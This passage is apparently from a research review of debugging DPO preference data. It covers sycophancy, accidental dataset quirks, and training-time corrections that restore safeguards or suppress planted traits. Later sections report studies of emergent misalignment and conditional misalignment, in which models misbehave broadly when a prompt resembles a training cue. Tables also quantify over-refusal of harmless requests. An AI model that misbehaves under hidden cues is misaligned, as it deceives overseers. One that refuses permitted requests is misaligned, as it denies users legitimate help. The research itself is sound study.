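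Reversing the labels gave the most convincing result. When Olmo was trained with DPO to prefer Qwen3 32B's responses over a smaller model's, it gave up correct answers 35% of the time. When the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected responses, the rate was 0.6%, well below the 12% at the SFT checkpoint. Both runs used the same prompts and responses, so the difference must come from the labels. Supervised fine-tuning on Qwen3 32B's responses alone raised the rate less than half as much as DPO did, which suggests that the contrast with the smaller model matters more than imitation of the larger one.

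The GPT-judged pairs had a weaker effect, probably because they mix responses from 23 models. Tulu 3's original pairs also come from a pool of models, and sycophancy in the official Tulu 3 8B fell slightly after DPO. When Blank and colleagues rewrote the responses to the same prompts with the two Qwen models, sycophancy more than doubled.

A developer could use this as a forecast without reading any pairs, by testing the two models that will write the responses and comparing how often each shows the behaviour. This would take much less compute than training. But the evidence covers only one behaviour, and the developer would have to think of testing for it.

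### Batches of data with their own quirks

Developers assemble post-training data from many smaller datasets, and each can contain an accidental pattern that the model learns as if it were a general rule. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) traced several of Tulu 3's odd behaviors to such datasets. Their tool, TURF, uses a language model to describe every training prompt and response in ten short phrases each. Given a faulty answer, it finds the 1,000 phrases about training responses that best match the fault and counts the kinds of prompt paired with those responses.

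One fault was that Tulu 3 sometimes wrote code when a user asked an ordinary question in formal language. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses come from a single coding dataset. The model had apparently learned that formal wording is a sign that the user wants code. Other habits had similar causes:

- About 250 training prompts ask when someone invented a thing they didn't invent, and the response corrects the mistake. The model then also denied true claims, such as Benjamin Franklin's invention of the lightning rod.
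- Only 220 of some 940,000 prompts teach the model that Ai2 made it, but it sometimes said the same of other companies' models.
- One mathematics dataset often combines LaTeX, a notation for formulas, with responses that use a Python tool for algebra. Tulu 3 can't run that tool, so it makes up the output. Adding LaTeX to other mathematics problems, without changing their meaning, made the model use the tool 50% more often and lowered its accuracy.

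Murray and colleagues tested the inventor example by training models on different versions of the data. Removing the false-invention prompts or adding questions about true inventions made the model less likely to deny true facts. Leaving out the rest of the dataset those prompts came from, which teaches the model to challenge users, also made it less argumentative in general, so the habit depended on more than the false-invention prompts.

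All of these examples come from supervised fine-tuning data. The researchers also tracked three other habits through Tulu 3's later training. DPO strengthened some and weakened others, and the researchers found no simple way to predict which. They suggest that the features favoured by the preference pairs might explain the changes. Goodfire's pipelines measure those features, so Tulu 3 would be a good test of whether the pipelines can predict how DPO changes a habit the model already has.

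Preference datasets also contain batches. Dolci's delta-learning pairs made Olmo more sycophantic than its GPT-judged pairs did, and the pond stories form a compact group with its own subject and style. It is reasonable to expect preference pairs to contain other accidental rules like those TURF found, but no one has yet traced them as carefully.

### When a finding is a defect

A forecast can identify what a model will learn from a dataset, but someone still has to decide whether that behavior is a defect. Invented links are easy to judge, because no user wants a reference that doesn't exist. For most of the other findings, the answer depends on what the developer wants from the model.

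The pond stories are a good example. Crude humour about fish is harmless, and a user who asks for it can fairly complain if the model refuses. Calling compliance a defect would be inconsistent with counting fewer needless refusals as a benefit. But a developer may object for other reasons. The printed prompts ask for descriptions of the characters' naked bodies, and one of the characters is the hero of a children's film. Nearly 800 pairs is also a lot of training data for one joke. Most people would call it a fault if pond scenes began to appear in ordinary stories, as goblins did in ChatGPT's answers, but the researchers tested only prompts that asked for the genre.

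Fiction is harder to judge when the subject is dangerous. A novelist can have a good reason to write about an illegally modified gun, and a model that refuses every dark scene is of little use for fiction. The concern is whether the response contains instructions that would work outside the story. Training on a pair whose chosen response is a tense scene without such instructions teaches the model something useful, but it weakens a safeguard if the chosen response includes them. A method that only measures whether the response refuses may not distinguish these cases.

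In other cases the preference label is defensible, but the model applies what it learned too widely. Encouragement that may be good teaching for a confused physics student misleads someone with a meaningless equation. A table that helps a reader compare five phones gets in the way when the answer is one line. Murray and colleagues similarly describe most of the faults they found as normal behaviours in the wrong context.

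A developer therefore has to check both the chosen response in its original pair and the trained model's answers to other prompts. If the chosen response is bad, as with the invented links, the pair is defective. If the response is good but the model overuses a habit it learned from the pair, deleting the pair may remove useful training data, and adding examples where the habit doesn't apply may be better.

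## Correcting for an unwanted concept during training

A developer who finds an unwanted concept in a preference dataset can change the training instead of the data. For example, if the labels favour responses that mention goblins, Bhalla and colleagues add something to the training that already accounts for this preference, so that the model can fit the labels without learning to mention goblins. They call this "explaining away", after the idea in statistics that a wet lawn is weaker evidence of rain if you know a sprinkler was on.

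They put the correction in one of three places: the loss (reward shaping), the model's activations (activation steering) or the prompt (inoculation prompting).

### Reward shaping

Reward shaping subtracts a concept's score from the reward:

$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\,s_u(x,y)$$

Here $s_u(x,y)$ is a score, for example from a probe, for how strongly the response expresses the unwanted concept $u$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. The score approximates $\log c_u$ in the earlier sum of concepts. If the score equals $\log c_u$ exactly and $\lambda=1$, the unwanted term disappears from the sum. A larger $\lambda$ penalizes the concept, and a negative one amplifies it.

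DPO has no explicit reward to subtract from, so the correction goes inside the sigmoid, next to the margin $m$:

$$\mathcal L=-\,\mathbb E\left[\log\sigma\left(m+\lambda\left[s_u(x,y^+)-s_u(x,y^-)\right]\right)\right]$$

The sign is now positive because the added concept term accounts for part of the preference, and the model only has to learn the rest. If fitting a label takes a total of 5 inside the sigmoid and the concept term contributes 2, the model's own margin has to reach 3.

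In the egg example, suppose the chosen response, with its goblin joke, scores 2.5 for goblins, the rejected one scores 0.5, and $\lambda=1$. The concept term is then 2. Before the first training step, $m=0$, so the pair's weight in the gradient is $\sigma(-2)$, or about 0.12, instead of 0.5. An ordinary pair would reach that weight only after training had raised its margin to 2.

The lower weight applies to everything in the pair, including the correct boiling time. The correction can separate learning the correct time from learning to mention goblins only by changing the balance between many pairs. For example, the chosen response might give the right time in all 100 pairs of a dataset, while a goblin appears only in the chosen response in 60 pairs, only in the rejected response in 20, and in neither in the other 20. Adding up the starting weights gives the initial push towards each property.

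| Size of the concept term | Net push towards goblins | Push towards the right time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary DPO) | 20 | 50 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 41 |
| 2 | −10 | 35 |

The term lowers the weight of the 60 pairs that favour goblins and raises the weight of the 20 that oppose them. At $\lambda = 1$, it nearly cancels the push towards goblins and keeps most of the push towards the useful behaviour. At $\lambda = 2$, it overcorrects, and training initially makes goblins less likely. But if every chosen response had a goblin and no rejected one did, the term would shrink both pushes together, and no value of $\lambda$ could remove one while keeping the other.

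### Steering and inoculation

Activation steering and inoculation prompting make the unwanted concept more likely while the model trains. Steering adds a multiple of the concept's direction to the activations at one layer, $\mathbf h\leftarrow\mathbf h+\alpha\mathbf v_u$. Inoculation adds an instruction $s$ to the prompt, such as a request to mention goblins. The concept score is then the amount by which the change raises the log-probability of a response under the SFT checkpoint:

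$$A_{\text{steer}}(x,y)=\log\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\alpha}(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

$$A_{\text{prompt}}(x,y)=\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x,s)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\alpha}$ is the checkpoint with steering. Either score can replace $s_u$ in the corrected loss. Bhalla and colleagues treat the two alike because of an earlier result that both add to the log-odds of a concept. A prompt supplies evidence for the concept, and steering raises its prior probability.

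A developer doesn't have to compute these scores separately. In the formatting experiments below, only the model in training receives the inoculation instruction, while the frozen reference model receives the original prompt. The two models start identical, so the margin begins at $\beta[A(x,y^+)-A(x,y^-)]$ instead of 0, just as if the developer had added the term by hand. After training, the developer removes the instruction or steering, and the model should then express the concept about as often as it did before DPO.

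Concept ablation fine-tuning, a related method from 2025, removes the concept during training instead of adding it. For a direction of length 1, it replaces $\mathbf h$ with $\mathbf h-(\mathbf v_u^\top\mathbf h)\mathbf v_u$, so the model can't use that direction to fit the data. Bhalla and colleagues include it in their theory but not in their experiments, because they wanted to be able to raise or lower a concept's contribution to the reward, and ablation can only remove it.

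### Reducing one kind of formatting

The most detailed comparison of these methods used Llama 3.1 8B, trained on Dolci, and the five formatting attributes from the earlier text search: bold type, em dashes, emoji, horizontal lines and tables. Each run targeted a single attribute, and Bhalla and colleagues then measured all five. They reported the results as recovery, where 0% is the rate after ordinary DPO and 100% is the rate at the SFT checkpoint. The comparison also included two kinds of filtering:

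- Example filtering drops every pair that a text search flags for the attribute.
- Token filtering keeps the pair but excludes the flagged words from training.

Token filtering, reward shaping and steering all need a way to measure or represent the attribute. The team tried a difference of means, a linear probe and SAE features for all three methods. It also tried an attention probe, which takes earlier tokens into account, for filtering and shaping. For steering, it tried ReFT, a small trained module that edits activations. For most of these tools, the team generated 1,680 prompts per attribute, each with one response that had the attribute and one that didn't. The SAE features, one per attribute, came from a published SAE.

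Token filtering and reward shaping gave the strongest and most consistent results. They brought the rate of formatting close to its level before DPO, usually with little loss of capability, though the results depended heavily on the choice of tool. Token filtering suits this problem because a bold marker or an emoji is only a few characters long. The methods were ranked by an average that also counts reductions in attributes the run wasn't targeting, which favours methods with broad effects.

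All the methods strongly affected other attributes. A developer who tried to reduce bold type would also get fewer tables or emoji. The linear probes behaved like detectors of formatting in general. SAE features caused fewer side effects but reduced the target attribute less.

A small extension of the sum of concepts can describe both problems. Suppose the score for bold type is

$$s_{\text{bold}}=\kappa\log c_{\text{bold}}+\rho\log c_{\text{table}}$$

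where $\kappa$ is the share of the bold-type reward that the score captures and $\rho$ is how much it also responds to tables. Subtracting $\lambda s_{\text{bold}}$ leaves a fraction $1-\lambda\kappa$ of the reward for bold type and $1-\lambda\rho$ of the reward for tables. The table uses invented values with $\lambda=1$.

| Tool | $\kappa$ | $\rho$ | Reward left for bold type | Reward left for tables |
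|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad probe | 0.9 | 0.6 | 10% | 40% |
| Narrow SAE feature | 0.4 | 0.05 | 60% | 95% |

Bhalla and colleagues attribute the SAE results to the narrowness of single features. A feature for bold type in Markdown may not respond to tables, but it may also miss bold type in LaTeX. Increasing $\lambda$ would then penalize Markdown bold too heavily without reducing LaTeX bold. Combining all the features for bold type might work better, but someone would have to find them and check that none responds to other formatting.

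The side effects may not bother a developer who wants plainer answers in general, but they are a problem for one who wants to remove only the emoji and keep tables for comparing products.

### Restoring safeguards

Bhalla and colleagues next tried to stop DPO from making models more willing to answer harmful requests. They found a refusal direction in each SFT checkpoint by comparing its activations for harmful and harmless prompts. A response's refusal score was its highest projection onto this direction at any token. They computed the scores before training, standardized them and used them in three ways.

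For reward shaping, they set $\lambda$ to a negative value to strengthen refusal. Suppose the chosen response complies, the rejected one refuses, and the chosen response's refusal score minus the rejected one's is −1. With $\lambda=-5$, the concept term is 5 and the pair starts with a weight of 0.007, so it has almost no effect on training at first. If the chosen response is the refusal instead, the term is −5 and the starting weight is 0.993. The weight stays high until the model's own margin has grown enough to offset the term. Reward shaping can therefore teach more refusal than the labels alone would, whereas filtering can only remove some of what the data would teach.

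The researchers filtered the data by dropping up to 5% of the pairs, starting with those whose rejected response was much more of a refusal than the chosen one. In a separate steering method, they selected pairs in which the chosen response was the refusal and steered the model away from refusing while it trained on that response. Training would then have to push the model harder towards refusal to fit the label.

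The table gives the share of harmful responses on the safety benchmarks, followed by the share of harmless requests the model refused. Lower is better for both. Each method appears at its best reported setting.

| Model | Before DPO | Ordinary DPO | Steering on chosen responses | Filtering | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% / 11.2% | 21.7% / 1.2% | 5.9% / 18.0% | 15.6% / 4.0% | 4.0% / 15.6% |
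| Olmo 3 7B | 12.0% / 10.4% | 13.2% / 2.0% | 9.4% / 8.4% | 5.8% / 6.8% | 1.4% / 19.6% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 9.0% / 10.0% | 14.3% / 0.0% | 11.6% / 0.4% | 5.1% / 2.4% | 3.4% / 3.6% |
| Tulu 3 70B | 7.4% / 11.6% | 19.7% / 2.4% | 17.9% / 1.6% | 5.0% / 6.0% | 0.3% / 14.4% |

Reward shaping produced the fewest harmful responses in every model. General capability, measured by OLMES, stayed within about one point of ordinary DPO, slightly higher in two models and slightly lower in the other two. The main drawback was that three of the four models refused more harmless requests than they had before DPO, and Olmo 3 7B refused nearly a fifth of them.

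Bhalla and colleagues consider reward shaping the best method overall, but there is also a good case for filtering, which beat the SFT checkpoint on both measures in all four models. Reward shaping did so only in Olmo 3.1 32B. Goodfire writes that debugging the data turns the trade-off between safety and performance into an improvement in both. The filtering results support this relative to the SFT checkpoint, but filtering made every model refuse more harmless requests than ordinary DPO did.

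A weaker correction might improve the balance for reward shaping. The two smaller models used the strongest correction tested, $\lambda=-5$, and the two larger ones used $\lambda=-2$. The team tried several strengths on the smaller models but only one on the larger ones, so the table does not reliably show how the methods compare across model sizes.

### Why steering worked less well

Steering on chosen responses helped Llama a lot, but it also made the model refuse 18% of harmless requests. It helped the other models much less, and it cut harmful responses in Tulu 3 70B by less than two points.

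To find out why, the researchers steered each trained model by different amounts on 200 held-out prompts and recorded how often it refused. Pushing the activations away from refusal had less effect on models trained with this kind of steering. The reduction was smaller but still present when they recomputed the refusal direction from the trained model, so a rotation of the direction can't fully explain it. After training with the other methods, steering along the direction affected refusal much as before.

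This suggests the models partly learned to compensate for the steering. During training, the steering applied a constant push at one layer that made refusals less likely, and the models could fit the labels by becoming less sensitive to that push. Once the steering is removed, this lower sensitivity does little to make the models refuse. Reward shaping doesn't act on any particular layer, so the models can fit the corrected labels in other ways.

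Bhalla and colleagues had more success when they steered on rejected responses, in pairs where the chosen response complied and the rejected one refused. They describe this as steering positively in the main text, but list a strength of −10 in the results table, which is away from refusal. Only the negative sign fits the loss, because steering away from refusal makes the rejected response less likely from the start. The margin is then already positive, so the model learns little from the pair. Steering towards refusal would lower the margin and increase the pressure on the model to stop refusing.

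In Tulu 3 70B, the only model with published figures for this version, harmful responses fell from 19.7% to 8.8%. The model refused 1.2% of harmless requests, the lowest rate of any method for that model, and was as capable as the one trained with ordinary DPO. Reward shaping prevented more harmful responses, but a developer who cares about needless refusals could reasonably prefer this version.

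Inoculation prompting rarely produced any improvement in safety, and never consistently, so the team left it out of the comparison.

### Habits tied to particular prompts

The corrections did much worse on the four narrow habits in Dolci. The table gives the best result for each method the team tried on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Habit | Before DPO | Ordinary DPO | Best reward shaping | Best filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
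| Broken links on sensitive topics | 37 | 412 | 399 | 354 |
| Praise in physics answers (1 to 7) | 1.32 | 2.18 | 1.80 | Not tried |
| Benchmarks named correctly | 8% | 25% | 23% | 28% |
| Pond fan fiction (average rating) | 3.26 | 3.87 | Not tried | 3.83 |

The only statistically significant reduction was in broken links, and it came from a filter that removed pairs with links in the chosen response. None of the corrections made during training significantly reduced any of the four habits. With weak reward shaping, the link count was slightly higher than with ordinary DPO (429 versus 412).

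The link result also shows that the habit depended little on the most obvious examples. The text search should have removed nearly every chosen response with a web address, yet the model still produced more than nine times as many broken links as before DPO. Something else it learned must have encouraged them. It may have learned to write longer, more detailed lists of resources, which naturally include links.

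The benchmark result supports the same conclusion. For this habit, the team added a fixed amount to the margin of every relevant pair instead of scoring each one. Adding 5 gives a pair a starting weight of 0.007, which nearly deletes it. The score hardly changed, and deleting the cluster didn't lower it either, so most of the increase probably came from the rest of the dataset.

One would expect these failures if the concepts aren't independent. "Praise in physics answers" combines a subject, a tone and a judgement about the user's question, and the model may learn the tone from encouraging answers on any subject. If developers suppress praise only in the physics pairs, the model can still learn it from the others. Suppressing praise everywhere would also remove encouragement that the developers want.

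Bhalla and colleagues suggest that future methods should represent how concepts relate to one another. A developer could then reduce bold type without changing formatting as a whole, or discourage agreement with false claims while keeping the model polite. Goodfire expects that reducing invented links will require other methods, such as rewriting some of the data or using reinforcement learning to reduce hallucinations.

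General sycophancy was also difficult to reduce. As the researchers increased the strength of reward shaping, the average over their 15 sycophancy tasks returned to roughly its level at the SFT checkpoint and then stopped falling. The strongest settings only lowered general capability. DPO had hardly changed this average, so there was little to correct. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that a concept is hard to modify when the preference data contains too little signal about it. The average may not be the best test, though, because it could hide an effect on the narrower form of sycophancy that Blank and colleagues measured.

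### Making a model more playful

Reward shaping was much more effective at strengthening a broad trait. Bhalla and colleagues built a direction for playfulness with the method from *Persona Vectors*. They reversed the correction so that DPO would amplify the trait, and tried strengths from 1 to 32. Claude Opus 4.7 rated how much more playful the resulting models' answers to 100 prompts were than the ordinary DPO model's, from 0 (no more playful) to 4 (dominated by the trait).

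Playfulness rose steadily with the strength of the correction, but capability fell. The average score over the 17 OLMES tasks dropped by 1.4 points at a strength of 4 and by 10.7 points at 32. At the highest strength, accuracy on a set of logic puzzles fell from 25.5% to almost zero. The playfulness direction was clear enough to amplify, but it was not independent of the model's other abilities, since a very playful model was much worse at logic and mathematics.

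Limiting the correction to suitable prompts avoided most of this harm. In a second experiment, the team amplified a poetic style only in the roughly 6,400 pairs (2.4% of Dolci) whose chosen response was creative writing. The model's stories and poems became less formulaic and more metaphorical, while its other answers hardly changed. Its rating on a creative-writing benchmark rose by 40 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 56% of direct comparisons with the ordinary DPO model. At amplification strengths from 1 to 64, average capability never fell by more than 0.9 points.

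Bhalla and colleagues see the two experiments as evidence that the earlier failures came from sparse data rather than a basic limit of reward shaping. The number of examples can't be the whole explanation, because the poetic subset was smaller than the set of pairs with links, which made up 3.75% of Dolci. How easily a concept separates from others probably matters more. Amplifying a trait only requires it to appear more often, no matter which pairs the model learns it from. Suppressing a habit is harder because the correction has to counteract everything in the training data that encourages it, including sources the developer doesn't know about.

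### Inoculation prompting in other kinds of training

Inoculation prompting has worked better in supervised fine-tuning, where two groups developed it at about the same time. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics problems answered in Spanish and in capital letters. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts and removed it afterwards, the model answered new questions in English but still often used capitals.

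They also used it against emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general. Training with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the general misbehaviour on three datasets, but the models still learned the narrow task.

The instruction has to describe the trait in a way the model already understands. An irrelevant prompt did not have the same effect. Tan and colleagues first taught Qwen2.5 7B that a character named Bob speaks Spanish. "You are Bob" then worked about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish. The same method had a weaker effect with Alice, a character who writes in capitals.

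Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, looked for a way to choose the instruction before training. They measured how strongly each candidate brought out the unwanted behaviour in the original model. In four cases, this correlated with how well the instruction prevented the model from learning the behaviour, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth, none of the instructions brought out the behaviour, probably because the base model didn't follow instructions, so the test couldn't rank them.

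This could explain why inoculation failed to protect the safeguards in Goodfire's study. An SFT checkpoint that usually refuses harmful requests may keep refusing even when instructed to comply. The instruction would then barely raise the probability of a compliant answer, and $A_{\text{prompt}}$ would be close to zero. Bhalla and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The wording of the instruction can matter a lot. Wichers and colleagues trained Gemma 2B on conversations in which the user was always right and the model praised them. This also taught the model to accept wrong answers. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced this habit, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. Instructions to praise the user reduced praise but mostly did not reduce agreement with wrong answers. Similarly, a developer who corrected only the praise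 in Dolci's physics answers might leave the model just as willing to accept a nonsensical theory.

Preliminary experiments suggested that the protection from inoculation weakens with longer training. In two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested, inoculation also made the model more likely to misbehave when a user asked it to.

### When the unwanted behaviour comes back

An inoculated model can still learn the unwanted behaviour but associate it with the training instruction, much as clean examples led Clarke and colleagues' model to associate cheating with an unusual system prompt. Tan and colleagues brought back general misbehaviour in their insecure-code models with a short system prompt about writing code, even though the models had never seen that prompt in training.

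*Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports the same problem with inoculation and two other remedies, mixing in harmless data and training on harmless data afterwards. Models that look safe in ordinary tests can misbehave broadly when a prompt resembles the training context. Including written reasoning in the training data helped, cutting DeepSeek-V3.1's misaligned answers from 18.4% to 3.1% when the exact inoculation prompt was restored. The paper contrasts its results with Anthropic's experience in production reinforcement learning, where inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90%.

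Later work has studied which prompts bring the behaviour back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the most effective prompts produced activations closer to those from the inoculation context, so a developer could use activations to choose which prompts to test. The cue does not have to make sense as an instruction. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) applied inoculation at an earlier stage of training, using an invented token in the system prompt. Even prompts that negated the inoculation often brought out misaligned behaviour.

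*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests a possible remedy. After inoculation, the model answers prompts without the instruction, and further training teaches it to give the same answers when the instruction is added back. A developer who uses inoculation during DPO could add this step, but would still need to test the model with paraphrases of the instruction and similar prompts. Reward shaping puts no instruction in the prompt, so it does not create this particular trigger.

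## Removing, relabelling and rewriting the data

A developer can edit the preference pairs and then run ordinary DPO, instead of correcting the objective. They can delete a pair, swap its labels, rewrite one or both responses, or add new pairs. In the egg example, only the chosen response has the right boiling time, the bold heading and the goblin joke. The table scores each property +1 if only the chosen response has it and −1 if only the rejected one does. Every pair starts with the same weight, so in a simple model these scores are proportional to how much DPO's first update promotes or suppresses each property.

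| Edit | Right time | Bold heading | Goblin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Delete the pair | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swap the labels | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Take the joke out of the chosen response | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Put a similar joke in the rejected response | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Add a pair that differs only in a goblin joke in its rejected response (total for both pairs) | +1 | +1 | 0 |

Deleting the pair removes the goblin lesson, but also the lesson about the correct boiling time. Swapping the labels is worse here, because it teaches the model to prefer the wrong time. Swapping makes sense only when the label is wrong, for example when a harmful answer was marked as better than a refusal. Rewriting keeps the useful lesson, but someone has to write the new text and check it.

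Adding a pair leaves the original in the data, and the two cancel exactly only at the first step. After that, the model can fit the original pair by learning the right time and the bold heading, so that pair's margin grows quickly and its weight falls. The model can fit the added pair only by avoiding goblins, so that pair keeps its weight for longer and the model ends up with a slight bias against goblins.

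### Planting a fault and taking it out

Bhalla and colleagues used rewriting to introduce faults with a known cause. They planted five traits in Llama 3.1 8B by altering the data for both stages of its training. For supervised fine-tuning, they rewrote 87,000 responses to show the trait. They describe this as about 5% of the data, although it is closer to 4% of the 2.15 million examples they list. For DPO, they took 13,680 prompts from Dolci, about 5% of the total, and discarded both responses to each. GPT-4.1-mini then wrote a chosen response that showed the trait and a neutral rejected one.

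They altered both stages because the ordinary SFT checkpoint rarely shows some of these traits, and DPO mostly amplifies what a model already does. Changing only the preference pairs could have worked with a lower $\beta$ and a higher learning rate, but it would have reduced general capability.

With both stages altered, the model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to OLMES tasks, which are mostly mathematics and logic problems. A twentieth of the preference data could have such a large effect partly because the same model wrote both responses in each new pair from the same template, so the trait was the main difference between them.

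For each trait, the team also built a direction from a separate set of examples. The table shows how well each direction recognized its trait in new text (F1, where 1 is perfect) and how well it produced the trait when added to the activations. The second score, from 0 to 2, also accounts for the text's fluency and relevance.

| Trait | What the planted responses did | Recognizing | Producing |
|---|---|---|---|
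| Goblin weave | Worked the word "goblin" into explanations | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Cheerfulness | Used an upbeat tone and exclamation marks | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Conflict avoidance | Took no position on contested questions | 0.97 | 0.20 |
| Formality | Wrote like a bureaucrat | 0.96 | 1.17 |
| Overconfidence | Made sweeping claims without any doubt | 0.97 | 1.58 |

The team then repeated DPO on the altered data with four corrections: reward shaping, steering, inoculation prompting and token filtering. All four could substantially reduce the planted traits, though the size of the reduction varied with the trait and the method. Token filtering was less reliable than the others on the broad traits, as one would expect, since a trait like formality runs through a whole response and can't be removed word by word. The paper plots a rate for each trait and correction but doesn't tabulate the values, so the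 corrections can't be ranked precisely.

Inoculation worked much better here than it had for safeguards, probably because these models had already seen the trait in supervised fine-tuning and could easily follow an instruction to show it.

The team left out the simplest remedy, deleting the planted pairs. They knew exactly which pairs those were, so deleting them would have amounted to an ordinary training run. A developer with a real dataset doesn't have such a list. The test was also favourable because GPT-4.1-mini wrote both the planted pairs and the examples used to derive the directions, so the directions may have matched the planted traits better than they would match a habit that arose by accident from the writing of 23 different models.

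The printed answers show the corrections working, with one exception. Asked to explain the lung disease sarcoidosis to a five-year-old, the uncorrected model blamed sneaky goblins, while the corrected one described clumps of cells like tiny balls of cotton. The exception involves a sixth trait, excessive hedging, which appears in the samples but not in the main results. A user asked for a legal reference about forged testimony from doctors that helped make marijuana illegal. The hedging model suggested a 1944 report on cannabis, with many qualifications. The corrected model confidently named Dudley and Stephens, a nineteenth-century English case about cannibalism at sea. This is only one answer, but it illustrates that removing hedges doesn't make a model better informed.

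### Did the pipeline find the goblins?

Goodfire's post presents the goblin experiment as a test of the whole method. It says the pipeline could both identify "goblin mode" and intervene on it, and concludes that "we can find and fix the bug". The paper supports only the claim about fixing it. The researchers chose the trait, built a direction for it from examples made for the purpose, and used that direction to correct the training. The paper does not report running either discovery pipeline on the altered data.

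Finding the goblins isn't a foregone conclusion, because several steps of the feature-conditioned pipeline could hide them:

- There may be fewer goblin-related SAE features than the 10 that the default ranking requires.
- Four mentions in a 500-token answer come to 0.8% of its tokens, if the feature is active on one token each time, which is below the 1% threshold.
- If the goblins were spread evenly, subtracting the average for the rest of the dataset would remove them, although the altered pairs might also be similar enough to form a cluster of their own.

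Running the pipeline on the altered dataset and reporting where goblins ranked would settle this. The test would need no further training, and repeating it with fewer altered pairs would show how rare a habit can be before the pipeline fails to detect it.

### When deleting the pairs isn't enough

In the real case of the fan fiction about a pond, the pipeline found the examples, but deleting them didn't help. Bhalla and colleagues tried one filter that removed the whole cluster of prompts (0.3% of Dolci) and another that removed only prompts that mention passing gas (0.1%). The average rating of the stories was 3.91 with the first filter and 3.83 with the second, compared with 3.87 after ordinary DPO.

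The likely reason is that the supervised fine-tuning data contains a larger cluster of the same stories, so the model had learned the genre before it saw any preference pairs. Other pairs in Dolci that don't mention a pond reward vivid fiction or going along with strange requests, and these could also make the model more likely to write such stories.

The exponential tilt shows how small the filter's effect could be. Suppose the SFT checkpoint is equally likely to write a typical pond story or a tamer one. If the general pairs add 1.0 to the log-odds of the typical story and the pond pairs add 0.1, the model writes the typical story 75% of the time after DPO. Removing the pond pairs lowers that to 73%.

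The planted traits also support this explanation. Bhalla and colleagues had to alter the data for both stages to create a habit that the model didn't have, so a developer may have to clean the data for both stages to remove one. That would be much more expensive, because supervised fine-tuning on about 2 million examples would have to be repeated before DPO could start. They don't report such a run, so their explanation is plausible but untested.

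Deletion works better when the preference pairs are the main cause of a behaviour. In Olmo 2, removing pairs cut the distractor habit by 63%, swapping their labels cut it by 78%, and dropping whole source models cut it by 84%. Filtering also helped to restore safeguards. For the two smaller models, dropping 5% of the pairs worked better than dropping 1% or 3%, so dropping more might have helped further.

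### What human votes reward

Relabelling is most useful when people consistently vote for something the developer doesn't want. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for finding such votes. It separates measurable preferences, which are the ways the two responses in a pair differ regardless of the labels, from expressed preferences, which are the differences that predict which response won.

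The method has three steps:

1. Convert both responses into text embeddings, subtract one from the other, and train a small SAE on the differences. It has only 32 features, of which about four are active for any pair. A positive value means that the first response has more of a property and a negative value means that the second one does.
2. Have GPT-5 describe each feature from five pairs in which it is strong. GPT-5 mini then applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if these judgements correlate significantly with its values.
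3. Estimate how much each feature affects the vote when length is held constant.

The third step uses a logistic regression,

$$\Pr(\text{first response wins})=\sigma\left(a+b_j z_j+g\,\ell\right)$$

where $z_j$ is the value of feature $j$, $\ell$ is the difference in word count, and $a$, $b_j$ and $g$ are fitted to the votes. Without the length term, any property of long answers would look popular if voters simply liked length. The researchers report the result as the average change in the chance of winning.

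The researchers applied the method to seven datasets after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding. The table shows some of the results. LMArena is a website where visitors vote for the better of two chatbots' answers, and PRISM and Community Alignment are collections of conversations about people's values.

| Dataset | Property of the response | Change in chance of winning (percentage points) |
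|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Avoids sexual descriptions or roleplay | −14 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |
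| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

LMArena and HH-RLHF favour opposite behaviour on safety, so a developer who mixes them trains the model on contradictory preferences. Reasonable votes could also mislead a model. Three-quarters of the annotators for Community Alignment describe themselves as left-leaning or centrist, so hostility to environmentalism probably doesn't explain their votes against responses that discuss sustainability. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability wasn't relevant to the questions. A model could still learn to avoid the subject when it is relevant. Swapping these labels would reward irrelevant answers, so it would make more sense to add pairs in which sustainability is relevant and the better response discusses it.

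The 32 features capture much of what can be predicted about the votes, but how much varies by dataset. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.67 on average, compared with 0.77 for a fine-tuned reward model (a model trained to score responses). Their improvement over guessing was 93% of the reward model's on LMArena but only 30% on HH-RLHF, so a developer using the method on HH-RLHF would miss most of what drives the votes.

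The study also compares the SAE with simpler methods, which Goodfire didn't do for its forecasts. Replacing the SAE with the most variable embedding dimensions reduced the number of features with reliable descriptions from 19.6 to 12.7 out of 32. Another method, in which a language model reads pairs and proposes principles, produced 28 significant predictors of the votes out of 50, compared with 43 for the SAE. It also missed the preference for unsafe answers on LMArena, though it did at least as well as the SAE on one of the five datasets. These tests measure how well each method describes the votes, so they don't show which would better predict the behaviour of a model trained on them.

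### Swapping 1,000 labels

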